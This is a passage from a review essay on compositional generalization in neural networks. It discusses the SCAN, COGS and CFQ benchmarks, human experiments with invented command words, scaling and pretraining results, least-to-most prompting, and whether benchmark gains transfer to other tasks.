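Training on the benchmark is the most serious departure. A network trained on SCAN's own commands can learn SCAN's quirks along with its rules. For example, each verb in SCAN stands for a single action, and several of the methods that solved "add jump" depend on this.

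Yet COGS, which Linzen created with Kim, appeared in the same year as his position paper, and there was a good reason to break his rule against training on the benchmark. A combination is new only relative to particular training data. Kim and Linzen knew that "hedgehog" never occurred as an object in training because they had written the training set. Nobody can be sure of that for a model trained on a large part of the internet. The rules therefore depend on one another. If every model learned from the same fixed text, a researcher could search that text for a combination before calling it new, and would have less need to train on the benchmark.

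### Why human learning might be worth copying

Better tests show which learners generalize well, but not how to build them. For that, Linzen relies on the idea that people generalize quickly because they have strong inductive biases, some innate and some learned from experience with many kinds of problems. He takes this idea from *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016).

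Their paper contrasts two views of intelligence. In the first, learning means finding patterns in many examples that predict the right answer. In the second, it means building a model of how the world works, which a person can use to explain what happened, imagine what might have happened and plan what to do. They think human thought is fundamentally of the second kind, and that pattern recognition supports it.

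Several ingredients make model-building fast enough to be useful. Infants already expect objects to persist and be solid, and they understand that other people have goals. These expectations carry over to new problems because, as the paper puts it, "physics still works the same way". A child who watches an expert play an unfamiliar video game assumes that the figure on the screen is seeking rewards and avoiding harm, which rules out most other interpretations of what the buttons do. Two other ingredients are compositionality, which lets a learner build new ideas out of old parts, and learning to learn, in which earlier tasks make later ones easier. The argument doesn't require any of these to be innate, because an expectation that is in place early in life can guide later learning wherever it came from.

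The case for copying these ingredients is that people were the best available example of a system that does such things well. This is a reasonable heuristic, but it doesn't prove that no other route exists. Lake, Ullman and colleagues themselves call AI without any inspiration from psychology "a perfectly reasonable and useful approach", and they quote the textbook remark that artificial flight succeeded once engineers stopped imitating birds. Their list of tasks at which people beat machines, which included speech recognition and language understanding, was easier to defend in 2016 than it is now.

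### How people learn invented commands

The argument also assumes that people generalize compositionally from a handful of examples. Fodor and Pylyshyn had supported this mostly with thought experiments, but readers who imagine interpreting "dax twice" are helped by already knowing the word "twice". *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019) tested the assumption with a miniature language made up entirely of unfamiliar words.

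Thirty people in the United States took part online. They read commands made of invented words and answered with rows of colored circles. Four of the words each stood for one color, so that "dax" might mean red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. The other three changed or combined what stood around them:

- "fep" repeats the color before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "blicket" alternates its two neighbours, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
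- "kiki" puts what follows it before what precedes it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

None of these has a natural one-word equivalent in English. Participants saw two examples of each, plus a few combinations, for a total of 14 study examples. The examples stayed on the screen during the test so that participants did not have to memorize them. One color word, "zup", had the same role as "jump" in SCAN. It appeared only on its own during study and then in every test command.

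Participants got 84.3% of the single-function test commands exactly right, and 76.0% of those that combined functions. The longest study examples had five words and four circles, but participants still got 72.5% of answers right when a test command had six words and six circles.

Lake and colleagues then trained recurrent networks on the same 14 examples, using the designs that had done best on SCAN and smaller versions of them. The networks went through the examples about 700 times, and none got more than 2.5% of the test commands right.

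The figures for people exclude participants who failed attention checks or did not finish the study phase in time. With everyone included, accuracy on the single functions was 72.0%, still far above the networks' accuracy. A larger problem is that the participants were adults who had used language all their lives, while the networks started from random weights. The experiment therefore shows that people bring something useful to the task, but not how they got it. Lake and colleagues name the origin of people's biases as a subject for later work.

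The participants' mistakes suggested which biases they brought to the task. In 24.4% of all errors, they translated the command word for word, giving each word one circle, as if "fep" were another color. Lake and colleagues call this tendency one-to-one. In 23.3% of the errors on commands with "kiki", participants joined the two parts in the order of the words instead of reversing them, which the researchers call iconic concatenation. They suspected a third bias, mutual exclusivity, which psychologists know from studies of children. A child who sees a ball and an unfamiliar spatula and hears "show me the zup" tends to pick the spatula, assuming that the ball already has a name.

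A second experiment looked for these biases in puzzles that had no single right answer. In one puzzle, participants learned that "dax" meant red and had to say what "zup" meant, with only red and blue available. Of 22 participants, 18 answered with one blue circle, and two more chose another meaning that differed from red. This preference for a new meaning weakened when the examples contradicted it or when there were more colors to choose from, so people do not apply it rigidly. Participants kept the order of the words in 93.9% of the trials about order, although no example had shown them how to join words. When mutual exclusivity and one-to-one conflicted, the answers split evenly.

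In a third experiment, 29 people interpreted seven commands, such as "fep", "fep fep" and "fep wif", without seeing any examples. Seventeen of them gave answers that fit all three biases perfectly, using a different circle for each word and putting the circles in the same order as the words.

These biases would help a lot on SCAN. On "add jump", a standard network can be misled by the rule that "jump" produces JUMP only on its own. Someone who expects each word to have one consistent meaning would not consider that rule. But the biases would also cause problems, since "twice" breaks the one-to-one pattern and "after" reverses the order of the actions. Lake and colleagues note more generally that the biases fit most of the words in SCAN and in the language they created, but mislead people about function words. They suggest building such biases into networks, which other researchers have since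 tried in various ways.

### Human-like in what respect

These results also make "human-like" harder to define. Participants got about one command in six wrong even in the easier stages, and in the third experiment 12 of the 29 departed from the common pattern. A model that matched the average participant would sometimes keep the order around "kiki", while one that always followed the rules would be unlike most people. Linzen's leaderboard avoids part of the problem because its tests are based on how an expert thinks the task should be done, rather than on what a sample of people did. But this makes correctness the standard and human learning a source of ideas for meeting it.

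Accuracy alone also can't show that a network learns as people do. Li and colleagues tested their CGPS network on the same invented language and reported that it beat the human average on one part of the task. To their knowledge, this was "the first time machines beat humans in a few-shot learning task". The result is impressive if the aim is correct answers, but a psychologist would want to know whether the network makes the mistakes that people make, which the result doesn't show.

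Linzen's later work separates the two aims more clearly than his 2020 paper does. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) discuss how well language models predict people's reading speed. People read a word faster when they can predict it, so a model that assigns high probability to the same words should forecast reading times well. Until about 2022, models that predicted the next word better also forecast reading times better, but among more powerful models the relationship has reversed.

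Oh and Linzen think that the models have become too good. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model predicts "Tupelo", while many readers never learned or have forgotten his birthplace. Models also keep a near-perfect record of the text so far. Readers struggle with "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" because they lose track of which animal did what, but the models' predictions do not reflect that difficulty. The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational, and Oh and Linzen call for experiments that vary readers' knowledge and memory directly.

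They add that superhuman prediction is harmless or even desirable in many applications, and a problem only for someone who wants a model of the human mind. For compositional generalization, this suggests a narrower goal than full human-likeness. An engineer might want a network to learn "fep" from two examples as people do, but not to lose track of the rat as they do. However, the biases that help people learn quickly also cause some of their errors, and a designer may not be able to get one without the other.

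### Whether anyone needs human-sized data

The gap in training data between language models and children has widened since 2020. Oh and Linzen note that an English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's language model Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion. T5's training text was more than a thousand times as large as the child's, and Llama 3's is about 150,000 times as large.

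Some people consider the comparison unfair because children also see, touch and interact with the world. In 2020, Linzen doubted that any plausible amount of such experience could make up for a difference of this size, and proposed testing this by adding images and other data to the training set. *The sample efficiency black hole*, a 2026 essay, argues that people born blind or deaf miss a great deal of sensory input but are no less intelligent for it. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* presents a theory that children's advantage comes from how they learn rather than how much information they receive. Oh and Linzen are more cautious than Linzen was in 2020. They suggest that a model may need images, or extra text in their place, before its predictions fully resemble a person's, since most people know that bananas are yellow from looking at them.

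Larger models are also unlikely to close the gap by themselves, according to *The sample efficiency black hole*. They learn more from each example, but in the usual equations for how a model's error falls with scale, the error includes one term that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the data grow. Even an infinitely large model would remove only the first term. The essay calculates that this would reduce the data needed for a given error by a factor of about ten, but the gap is a factor of thousands at least.

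An engineer can accept all of this and still ask why it matters. Linzen conceded in 2020 that a ranking that ignores training data may be exactly what someone needs when plugging a finished model into a larger system. The essay adds an economic argument that no one would hire a person who had to read every public program on the internet before writing one, but a company pays for a model's training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

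The amount of training data matters when scientists use neural networks to test theories of how children learn language. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025, with Linzen as a senior author) discusses an old argument in linguistics that children must have inborn biases because the sentences they hear fit many possible grammars. A network without such biases could refute the argument by learning the right grammar from the same evidence. But if it was trained on thousands of times more sentences than a child hears, it may have had evidence that no child ever gets, so its success proves little. Its training data may even include linguistics textbooks that discuss the test sentences.

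Wilcox and colleagues also give engineers reasons to want models that need less text, though these are less decisive. Such models would be useful for most languages and many specialized fields, which don't have trillions of words of text. Linzen had already remarked in 2020 that if machines learned as efficiently as Tsimane children, far fewer languages would count as short of data. Small datasets are also easier to inspect and correct. And when one training run costs tens of millions of dollars, few groups can afford to try an idea that will probably fail. Linzen and others have since applied a limit of 100 million words in a contest, the BabyLM Challenge.

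None of these answers applies to a company that works mainly in English and can buy examples of whatever its customers want done. Such a company still faces the problem SCAN was built to expose, which is how a model behaves when someone asks for a combination that nobody thought to include in training. *The sample efficiency black hole* treats this as a question about jobs more than about AI. Some jobs consist of common tasks that a company can cover in training, but others, including software engineering according to the essay, bring daily problems that are very different from any examples prepared in advance.

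## The case for general-purpose models trained on more and better data

A company that can't foresee its customers' requests could also train a general-purpose model on so much varied material that few requests are new in every respect. Researchers who favor this approach think compositional generalization needs neither methods designed around SCAN nor biases copied from people. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known argument for their position. Sutton drew his lesson from seventy years of AI research and wasn't writing about compositional generalization in particular.

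The argument starts from the falling price of computation. A researcher who treats computing power as fixed can improve a program mainly by adding human knowledge of the problem, and this can work well within a single project. But over a slightly longer period, much more computing power becomes available, and general methods that can use it do far better. One of Sutton's examples is the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which relied on massive, deep search. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game.

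Sutton concludes that because the world's complexity is endless, researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, and build in only methods that can discover such things. His list covers much of what the other two camps propose. Lake, Ullman and colleagues wanted machines to start with something like an infant's expectations about objects and agents, and a year after Sutton's essay, Gordon and colleagues built the symmetry between "jump" and "run" into their network. If Sutton is right, the network's 99.1% on "add jump" is the kind of short-term gain that built-in knowledge tends to produce.

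However, the lesson is a generalization from history, with no date by which the general method should win. Computing power is also useful only with suitable data. A Transformer five times larger did no better when trained only on the COGS training set. The argument for compositional generalization therefore has to be about data at least as much as about computing power.

### Ordinary Transformers, trained with more care

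Some early failures had little to do with a lack of data or specialized architecture. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, retrained ordinary Transformers on five benchmarks and found that several published scores were far too low. On COGS they raised accuracy from 35% to 81% without pretraining or any component designed for the task.

The largest single improvement came from training for longer. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, the common practice of regularly testing the network on in-distribution examples and ending training when the results stop improving. Any reasonable network soon gets nearly all such examples right, so early stopping can end training while accuracy on new combinations is still rising. Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code, changed nothing else, and got 65%. Most of the further improvement,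 to 81%, came from adjusting the learning rate and the scale of the vectors that represent words and their positions. That result was close to the 83% that a method with a special lexicon component reached the same year.

Csordás and colleagues found that two other changes helped with longer sequences. The first was to represent how far apart two words are, rather than label each word with its absolute position. A standard Transformer uses absolute positions, and can learn to end its output at positions where the training answers ended. The second change was to use the same weights in every layer. In a standard Transformer, each layer may learn only the operations that occur at its stage of the training examples, while shared weights make every operation available at every stage.

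With both changes, the network scored 100% on a version of SCAN's length split that allows training commands of up to 26 actions. It had about 30% fewer weights than the network it replaced, so greater size does not explain the score. On the usual split, where training stops at 22 actions, it scored 20%, about what Lake and Baroni had reported in 2017. Csordás and colleagues explain that 80% of the usual test set requires combinations that never appear in the shorter training commands. Their changes had mostly fixed the problem with length but not the problem with new combinations. Results on CFQ's MCD splits support this, since the average score rose only from 19% to 20%.

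The COGS result also needs care, because the average depends mostly on the lexical cases. Since COGS has no validation set for new combinations, Csordás and colleagues compared settings on the test set, so the settings may be overfitted to it. Still, a gain of 30 points from not stopping training early is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that some specialized methods had been compared with badly trained baselines.

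### More data before the test

Better settings hardly helped on CFQ, so researchers next changed the data. *-CFQ* (2020) describes larger versions of CFQ and how error rates change as the training set grows. More data kept helping on compositional splits, but these splits remained difficult at every training set size.

Pretraining offers variety without anyone having to write grammar rules, and by 2020 Furrer and colleagues were comparing it with specialized architectures. It also seems to help with shortcuts. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) studied the word-overlap shortcut that HANS exposes. Larger models were much less likely to use the shortcut, and their advantage seemed to come from pretraining. Longer training also led models to stop using it. Linzen had wanted evaluations that favor learners with a bias against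 such shortcuts, and these results suggest that scale can supply some of that bias without anyone designing it.

### SCAN in 22 examples

The most striking result for general-purpose models required no further training. A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) used such prompts on SCAN with code-davinci-002, a model in the GPT-3 family that OpenAI trained on both code and text.

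Their procedure has two stages. In the first, the model receives eight examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones, followed by the command to solve. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", it should list "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". In the second stage, the model receives 14 examples of commands with their translations and solves the pieces one at a time. After each step, the experimenters' program adds the answer to the prompt, so that the model can use it in the next step:

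1. "Look right" gives RTURN LOOK.
2. "Look around right" gives (RTURN LOOK) × 4.
3. "Look around right thrice" gives (RTURN LOOK) × 4 × 3.
4. "Walk twice" gives WALK × 2.
5. The whole command gives (RTURN LOOK) × 4 × 3 followed by WALK × 2.

The full answer has 26 actions, but the model writes it in shorthand, which an ordinary script then expands. Zhou and colleagues used the shorthand to save space in the prompt. It also means the model doesn't have to keep count while writing out as many as 48 actions, though they showed separately that the model could expand the shorthand with 99.7% accuracy after a few examples.

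This method solved 99.7% of the length split, with 13 errors. In seven of them the model treated "after" as "and", and in the other six it miscounted when "twice" or "thrice" followed "around". Specialized methods that solved the same split had learned from more than 15,000 examples. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of the field, counts such results as evidence that compositionality can emerge from in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt without changing the model's weights.

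Results with other prompts complicate this reading. Zhou and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, where the examples include intermediate reasoning. They used the same 14 translation examples and explanations, and left out only the decomposition. Accuracy was 16.2%, compared with 16.7% for bare examples. So 14 examples were enough for the model to solve nearly every command, but only when it first broke the command into pieces, and the researchers had shown it which pieces to use and in what order.

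The prompts also contained much other knowledge about SCAN. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translation examples to cover the meaning of SCAN commands completely, and included an explanation with each. For "jump right thrice", for example, they explained that the answer repeats the output of "jump right" three times. Together, the two prompts are nearly a grammar of SCAN written as worked examples.

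Zhou and colleagues report the same accuracy on every split, but the translation examples in their prompt also include phrases that some splits withhold from training. The examples contain "jump left" and "jump right thrice", which the "add jump" split withholds, and "turn around right", which the "around right" split withholds. The length split is the fairest test of the method, since no translation in the prompt has more than eight actions and the test answers have at least 24.

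### Harder grammars, longer prompts

CFQ queries use over 50 types and relations from Freebase, too many to demonstrate in a short prompt, and the same phrase can need a different translation in different questions. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, adapted least-to-most prompting to deal with both problems. They prompted code-davinci-002 to find the clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases in each question. A matching procedure then chose 4 to 35 relevant examples from a pool of 1,000, about 1% of the training set. The model solved simpler questions before the full one. These were complete questions, such as "What was directed by M3", so that each phrase kept its context.

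The approach averaged 95.0% on the MCD splits, compared with 90.9% for the best specialized system and 49.5% for the largest T5 model in the comparison, which was fine-tuned on the whole training set. On COGS it scored 99.2%, close to the best specialized system.

Decomposition mattered less here than on SCAN. On a sample of 500 questions from one MCD split, bare examples gave 80.8%, chain-of-thought prompting 87.2% and the full method 94.4%. Drozdov and colleagues ran each of the two simpler methods 16 times per question and took the most common answer, which helped those methods somewhat. But 80.8% is well above the fine-tuned T5's 65% on that split, which supports the claim that a general model can do much of this work by itself.

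Sutton might still object to how much people contributed. Drozdov and colleagues replaced the database's identifiers with readable names, which took about an hour and, by their own check, hardly changed the score of a fine-tuned T5. For COGS, they picked 89 examples by hand to cover the types of verb that linguists distinguish. COGS also has sentences with up to twelve nested clauses, which they handled by repeatedly prompting the model to extract the outermost clause until none was left. Although the model is general, the researchers put a good deal of linguistics into the procedure around it, including this rule for handling nesting.

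A supporter could reply that writing a prompt is much easier than designing an architecture, and that later models may need less help. This reply has some merit. Code-davinci-002 is from 2022, and developers have since trained models to work through a problem in steps before answering, so its 16% score on SCAN without decomposition is a poor guide to what current models can do.

### When scale is enough, and why

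None of these results explains why more data should produce compositional generalization. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied this in a setting where they controlled every part. (The first version of the paper had the bolder title *Scale leads to compositional generalization*.)

They define a family of tasks built from $M$ modules, of which each task combines up to $K$. In their main example every module $k$ is a matrix of numbers $\Theta_k$, and a task turns an input $x$ into

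$$f_z(x) = \Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k:\,z_k \neq 0} z_k\,\Theta_k\, x\Big).$$

The list $z$ specifies which modules the task uses and how strongly, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\Omega$ converts the result into the output. A plain feedforward network, with no built-in compositional structure, receives $x$ and a description of the task and has to produce $f_z(x)$. Redhardt and colleagues trained it on some combinations of modules and tested it on others, withholding between 12.5% and more than 99% of the combinations from training.

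With enough training tasks and a large enough network, performance on the withheld combinations became nearly perfect. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Given enough data, bigger networks consistently did better, even though they can also memorize more. The form of the task description mattered little. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks generalized whether they received the list $z$, an instruction in words, a scrambled code or a few examples of the task's inputs and outputs. In every case, they accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs.

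The paper also contains a theorem about how large such a network has to be. For any error $\varepsilon$ above zero, some network approximates the whole family to within $\varepsilon$ using on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + M$$

neurons. The number of combinations grows much faster than this. With 16 modules there are 560 ways to choose three, and with 32 there are 4,960. Doubling the modules at most roughly doubles the neurons needed for the general solution, while a network that memorizes has about nine times as many cases to store. As the family grows, the general solution becomes by far the simpler one.

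The theorem guarantees that this solution exists, but not that training finds it. Redhardt and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks tend to learn simple solutions, which would explain their results, but leave the proof as an open question. They also found that Transformers needed less data than plain networks, so architecture still affects data efficiency.

Scale worked only when the training tasks covered the modules well. Each module has to appear in training, and no group of modules may appear only in combination with one another. Otherwise, more than one rule fits the training data, and nothing in the data favors the right one. Networks also did clearly worse when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common. SCAN and COGS break these conditions almost by design. In SCAN, "jump" appears only by itself, and in COGS, "hedgehog" appears once. From this point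 of view, the benchmarks test how well a learner generalizes from training data that a sensible developer would try to improve. Several researchers have concluded that the variety of the training data matters more than its amount. A principle-driven researcher would answer that people can generalize from such data.

It is uncertain how far the result extends to large models. Redhardt and colleagues looked for signs of the same mechanism in four image generators, using prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". Like the smaller networks, the generators succeeded more often on kinds of prompts whose parts a linear readout could recover from their internal activity. But this is a correlation, and the paper cites many studies in which the gap in performance between familiar and new combinations did not close as models grew. In a later paper that cites this work, Moisio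 and colleagues still consider it unclear whether, or under what conditions, Transformers can generalize compositionally, although they acknowledge that the largest ones increasingly handle tasks and languages absent from their training data.

### What pretraining may already have shown the model

The main objection to pretrained models' scores is that the test combinations may not be new to the models. Web text used for pretraining almost certainly includes sentences saying that someone saw a hedgehog, which is the kind of sentence that COGS withholds from its training set.

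In 2022, Najoung Kim, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky tested how much this matters. They compare the problem to the "wug" test, in which a child hears "This is a wug" and then completes a sentence about two of them. A child who answers "wugs" must have applied a rule. If the experimenter had used "slug" instead, the child might just have remembered hearing "slugs".

They therefore replaced the words that COGS withholds from certain positions. In one version they used invented strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in the pretraining text of T5, the model they tested. In another they added new entries to the model's vocabulary, each with a new vector. They then fine-tuned T5 on the altered training set and made sure it had learned every training example with the new words. The model scored 83% on the original COGS and 64 to 69% with invented strings. With new vectors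 it scored 6 to 32%, depending on how they set the vectors' starting values.

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky also included a control. A model could fail on "The girl saw the bahufowu" because it can't process "bahufowu" in any position, so they tested each new word in positions where it had appeared in training. The figures below cover only lexical generalization.

| Form of the withheld words | Accuracy in new positions | Accuracy in familiar positions |
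|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Invented strings (four kinds) | 74.0–79.8% | 69.9–78.3% |
| New vectors, random starting values | 36.8% | 79.3% |
| New vectors, average of existing ones | 7.0% | 37.9% |

With invented strings, the model did no worse in new positions than in familiar ones, so most of that drop seems to come from the word being unfamiliar rather than from combining it in a new way. The original scores still overestimated how well T5 handles words it hasn't met, but this comparison gives little reason to think that it had simply remembered hedgehogs in object position. With new vectors, however, the model did worse in new positions by more than 40 points in one case and about 30 in the other, which an unfamiliar word alone can't explain.

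The vectors produced an even odder result with a smaller T5. It scored 75% without pretraining, 52% after pretraining on 50 million words or word pieces, 79% after 100 million, and 28% after full pretraining. The fully pretrained model also had by far the largest gap between new and familiar positions. Pretraining had apparently made the network dependent on vectors like those it had already learned. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports a similar contrast in an extension of the word-replacement experiment, where pretrained models lost a lot of accuracy when the words changed and models without pretraining did not.

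A system that applied abstract rules would treat "hedgehog", "bahufowu" and a new vector the same way once it had learned what each one means. T5 did not, so Kim, Linzen and Smolensky conclude that it lacks systematic generalization in this strict sense.

### Broad exposure as the intended solution

Someone who wants a useful model can accept these numbers without treating prior exposure as a flaw. Pretraining is meant to expose a model to as many words and structures as possible, and few users care whether it handles "hedgehog" by applying a rule or from memory. People have prior exposure to language too, including the adults who learned "fep" and "blicket".

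Kim, Linzen and Smolensky concede part of this. They think invented strings are representative of most unfamiliar words a deployed model will be given, and note that T5's scores on them remained competitive with some methods designed for compositional generalization. New vectors are harder to interpret because it isn't clear what would correspond to them in a human learner. In their view, the right test depends on the question. An engineer may only need to know whether a model can handle unfamiliar words, while a scientist may want to know whether it has learned a rule that works for any word.

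There is also evidence that pretraining gives models more than memorized test words. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, pretrained models only on languages other than English, or only on program code. Both kinds did significantly better than models trained from scratch on SCAN and COGS, which are in English. The result for other languages is more convincing, because code contains many English words. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse, which suggests that the pretraining data has to resemble language in some way. Drozdov and colleagues similarly argue that code-davinci-002 can't have memorized the answers to CFQ, since it did worse with simpler prompts. This is reasonable evidence against memorized answers, but the model may still have learned the words and structures beforehand.

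Prior exposure may matter more for structures. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts say in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* that no present-day model makes any headway on one COGS task. According to Moisio and colleagues, the same study found that pretrained language models had no trouble with it if they had seen the relevant structure. The first statement presumably refers to models that learn only from COGS. A supporter of general-purpose models would see this as a success, because the right data removed the difficulty. For Linzen, it would show that the task no longer tests what it was meant to, since the model has already seen the structure that COGS withholds.

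But no amount of text will contain every possible combination, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. The position therefore depends on something like Redhardt and colleagues' result that a model trained on enough different combinations of the parts can handle the rest. They could check this condition because they had written the tasks and knew which modules had appeared together. As they acknowledge, nobody knows the process behind real-world data well enough to do the same, so a developer who relies on broad exposure can't tell in advance which combinations the model will handle.

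## Whether gains on one suite carry over to another

A developer who can't tell in advance which combinations a model will handle has to rely on test scores. A score on SCAN or COGS helps only if it predicts how the model will do elsewhere, and the three positions differ on when it will.

If benchmark-driven researchers are right that gains on shared suites add up to a general ability, a method that raises accuracy on SCAN should also raise it at least somewhat on CFQ, and different suites should rank models similarly. Linzen's point about unintended regularities in datasets gives reason to doubt this for any method tuned to one suite, since other suites may not share those regularities. Supporters of general-purpose models expect pretraining to help on every suite and SCAN-specific knowledge to help only on SCAN. Both critics therefore expect SCAN-specific gains not to carry over to other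 suites. Finding that they don't would be a problem for benchmark-driven research, but it wouldn't favor one critic over the other.

### Two specialized networks on CFQ

In 2020, Furrer and colleagues tested this directly by applying specialized networks to CFQ. They chose CGPS, which separates the meanings of words from their order, to represent the methods designed around SCAN. It had done well on most SCAN splits and needed no additional information. They also tried the Neural Shuffle-Exchange Network (NSEN), which comes from research on networks that learn algorithms such as binary addition. Hand-written rules generate both SCAN and CFQ, so a network that is good at learning algorithms might also learn those rules.

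CGPS needed some adjustment to fit CFQ. It assumes that every output word comes from some input word, as JUMP comes from "jump", but a SPARQL query also contains terms such as SELECT, which correspond to nothing in the question. Furrer and colleagues therefore put extra tokens in front of every question, one for each output token without a counterpart, and searched for the settings that worked best on CFQ.

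The table gives some of their accuracies, in percent, and earlier ones they collected. The Evolved Transformer is a Transformer variant that an automatic search found while optimizing for translation. T5 is the pretrained Transformer from Linzen's comparison of leaderboards.

| Model | SCAN "add jump" | SCAN MCD | CFQ MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 0.0 | 6.1 | 14.9 |
| Transformer | 1.0 | 0.9 | 17.8 |
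| Evolved Transformer | 0.6 | 1.6 | 20.8 |
| CGPS | 98.8 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| NSEN | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| T5-small, no pretraining | 1.4 | 0.9 | 21.4 |
| T5-small | 84.1 | 6.9 | 28.0 |
| T5-base | 99.5 | 15.4 | 31.2 |
| T5-11B | 98.3 | 9.1 | 40.9 |

CGPS solved "add jump" almost completely, beating an LSTM with attention by almost 99 points, but on CFQ it scored less than half as much as that design. It also got only 2.0% of commands right on the MCD splits of SCAN, which use the same words and grammar as "add jump". The extra tokens, an awkward way to fit the network to CFQ, could explain its low score there, but the MCD splits required no such adjustment.

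Furrer and colleagues expected some of this, because CGPS is good at replacing one word with another and few test examples in an MCD split need only that. This would explain a small gain but not a loss. CGPS fell even further behind the general-purpose networks on splits with moderate compound divergence, where scores were not so close to zero. Furrer and colleagues concluded that its mechanism hurts performance when the mix of combinations changes between training and test.

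The evidence on specialized methods is narrower than the paper's general conclusion that, for the architectures tested, gains on one compositional benchmark "do not transfer to others". NSEN reached 98.3% on SCAN's random split but scored zero on all seven of the older compositional splits, so it had no gains to transfer. It never got above 56.6% even on a random split of CFQ. CGPS was therefore the only specialized method tested whose success on SCAN could have carried over. LANE and the grammar-writing network of Nye and colleagues had both solved SCAN's length split but were too new to include, and Furrer and colleagues thought that both would need substantial changes to work on CFQ.

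Reports conflict on GECA, a data-augmentation method that recombines fragments of the training data. Furrer and colleagues cite largely negative results by Ruis and colleagues on another compositional task. Katrapati and Shrivastava list GECA among several data-augmentation methods that they credit with large reductions in error on SCAN, COGS and CLEVR, a suite of questions about images.

### What pretraining added

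Gains from pretraining carried over better. Pretraining raised T5-small's score from 1.4% to 84.1% on "add jump" and from 21.4% to 28.0% on CFQ. Furrer and colleagues suspect that it gives similar words similar internal representations, so that a network can treat "jump" like "run". CGPS is designed to have much the same effect, but it lowered the score on CFQ.

They also made the CFQ task easier by changing the form of the answer. One CFQ question is "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?", where the codes stand for names. Its SPARQL query has four statements, one for each pair of director and film. Their intermediate representation writes this as `{M0, M1} directed {M2, M3}`, which follows the question more closely, and a simple program converts it back. The largest T5, trained on this form, averaged 42.1% on the MCD splits, compared with the previous best of 18.9%.

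Several changes contributed to this rise of about 23 points, which is often the headline result. T5-small without pretraining reached 21.4%. Pretraining the same network added 6.6 points, and moving to the largest pretrained model added another 12.9. The new answer format added the last 1.2 points, far less than the uncertainty of about nine points that Furrer and colleagues report for that score. They did not train a large T5 from scratch, so the table doesn't show how much of the 12.9 points a larger network would have gained without pretraining.

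Pretraining also didn't help in every case. On SCAN's length split, T5-small scored 19.4% without pretraining and 10.9% with it, and the largest T5 scored 2.0%. On CFQ, pretraining helped only on lengths seen in training. Larger T5 models did steadily better on CFQ's MCD splits, but on SCAN's MCD splits T5-base did better than the largest T5, which is about fifty times its size.

Ordinary improvements in architecture showed a similar pattern. On CFQ, the Evolved Transformer beat the Transformer, which beat the LSTM, the same order as in machine translation. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that general progress will lead to compositional generalization, though the gains were only a few points. On the MCD splits of SCAN, however, the LSTM came first.

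Models rank differently even across SCAN's older splits. T5-small beat a plain Transformer by 83 points on "add jump" but lost to it by 27 on "add turn left", which holds out combinations with a different command. Furrer and colleagues recommended the MCD splits as a single, more comprehensive measure, although in their own results models ranked differently on SCAN's MCD splits than on CFQ's.

### From SCAN to machine translation

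CFQ is still synthetic. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, asked whether improvements on SCAN help with translation between human languages. They changed the Transformer in two ways to make it more like a convolutional network, because convolutional networks do better than Transformers on "add jump".

One change was a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 in each layer that scales the output of attention. The other limited how far attention can reach. When a Transformer processes word $i$, it gives every word $j$ a score for how relevant it is. Chaabouni and colleagues added a term that depends on the distance between the two words:

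$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{ij}$$

The fraction measures how relevant word $j$ is to word $i$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are learned vectors of length $d$. Setting $b_{ij}$ to minus infinity beyond a certain distance prevents the network from using more distant words. In a softer version, adapted from T5, the network learns a value of $b$ for each distance. Another variant replaces attention with convolution.

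The table shows accuracy on two SCAN splits and BLEU for German-to-English translation. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Version | "Add jump" | "Around right" | German to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 3.4% | 97.6% | 34.64 |
| Gate | 17.2% | 85.2% | 34.28 |
| Gate and convolution | 25.7% | 38.4% | 33.44 |
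| Gate and fixed distance limit | 33.6% | 97.6% | 34.32 |
| Gate and learned distance term | 43.0% | 92.6% | 34.66 |

Every modification improved "add jump", but none improved German translation by more than a trivial amount, and three made it slightly worse. Convolution hurt translation the most and also lowered the score on "around right" by 59 points. Only the version with the learned distance term did about as well as the plain Transformer in translation, so Chaabouni and colleagues used it for their main remaining tests.

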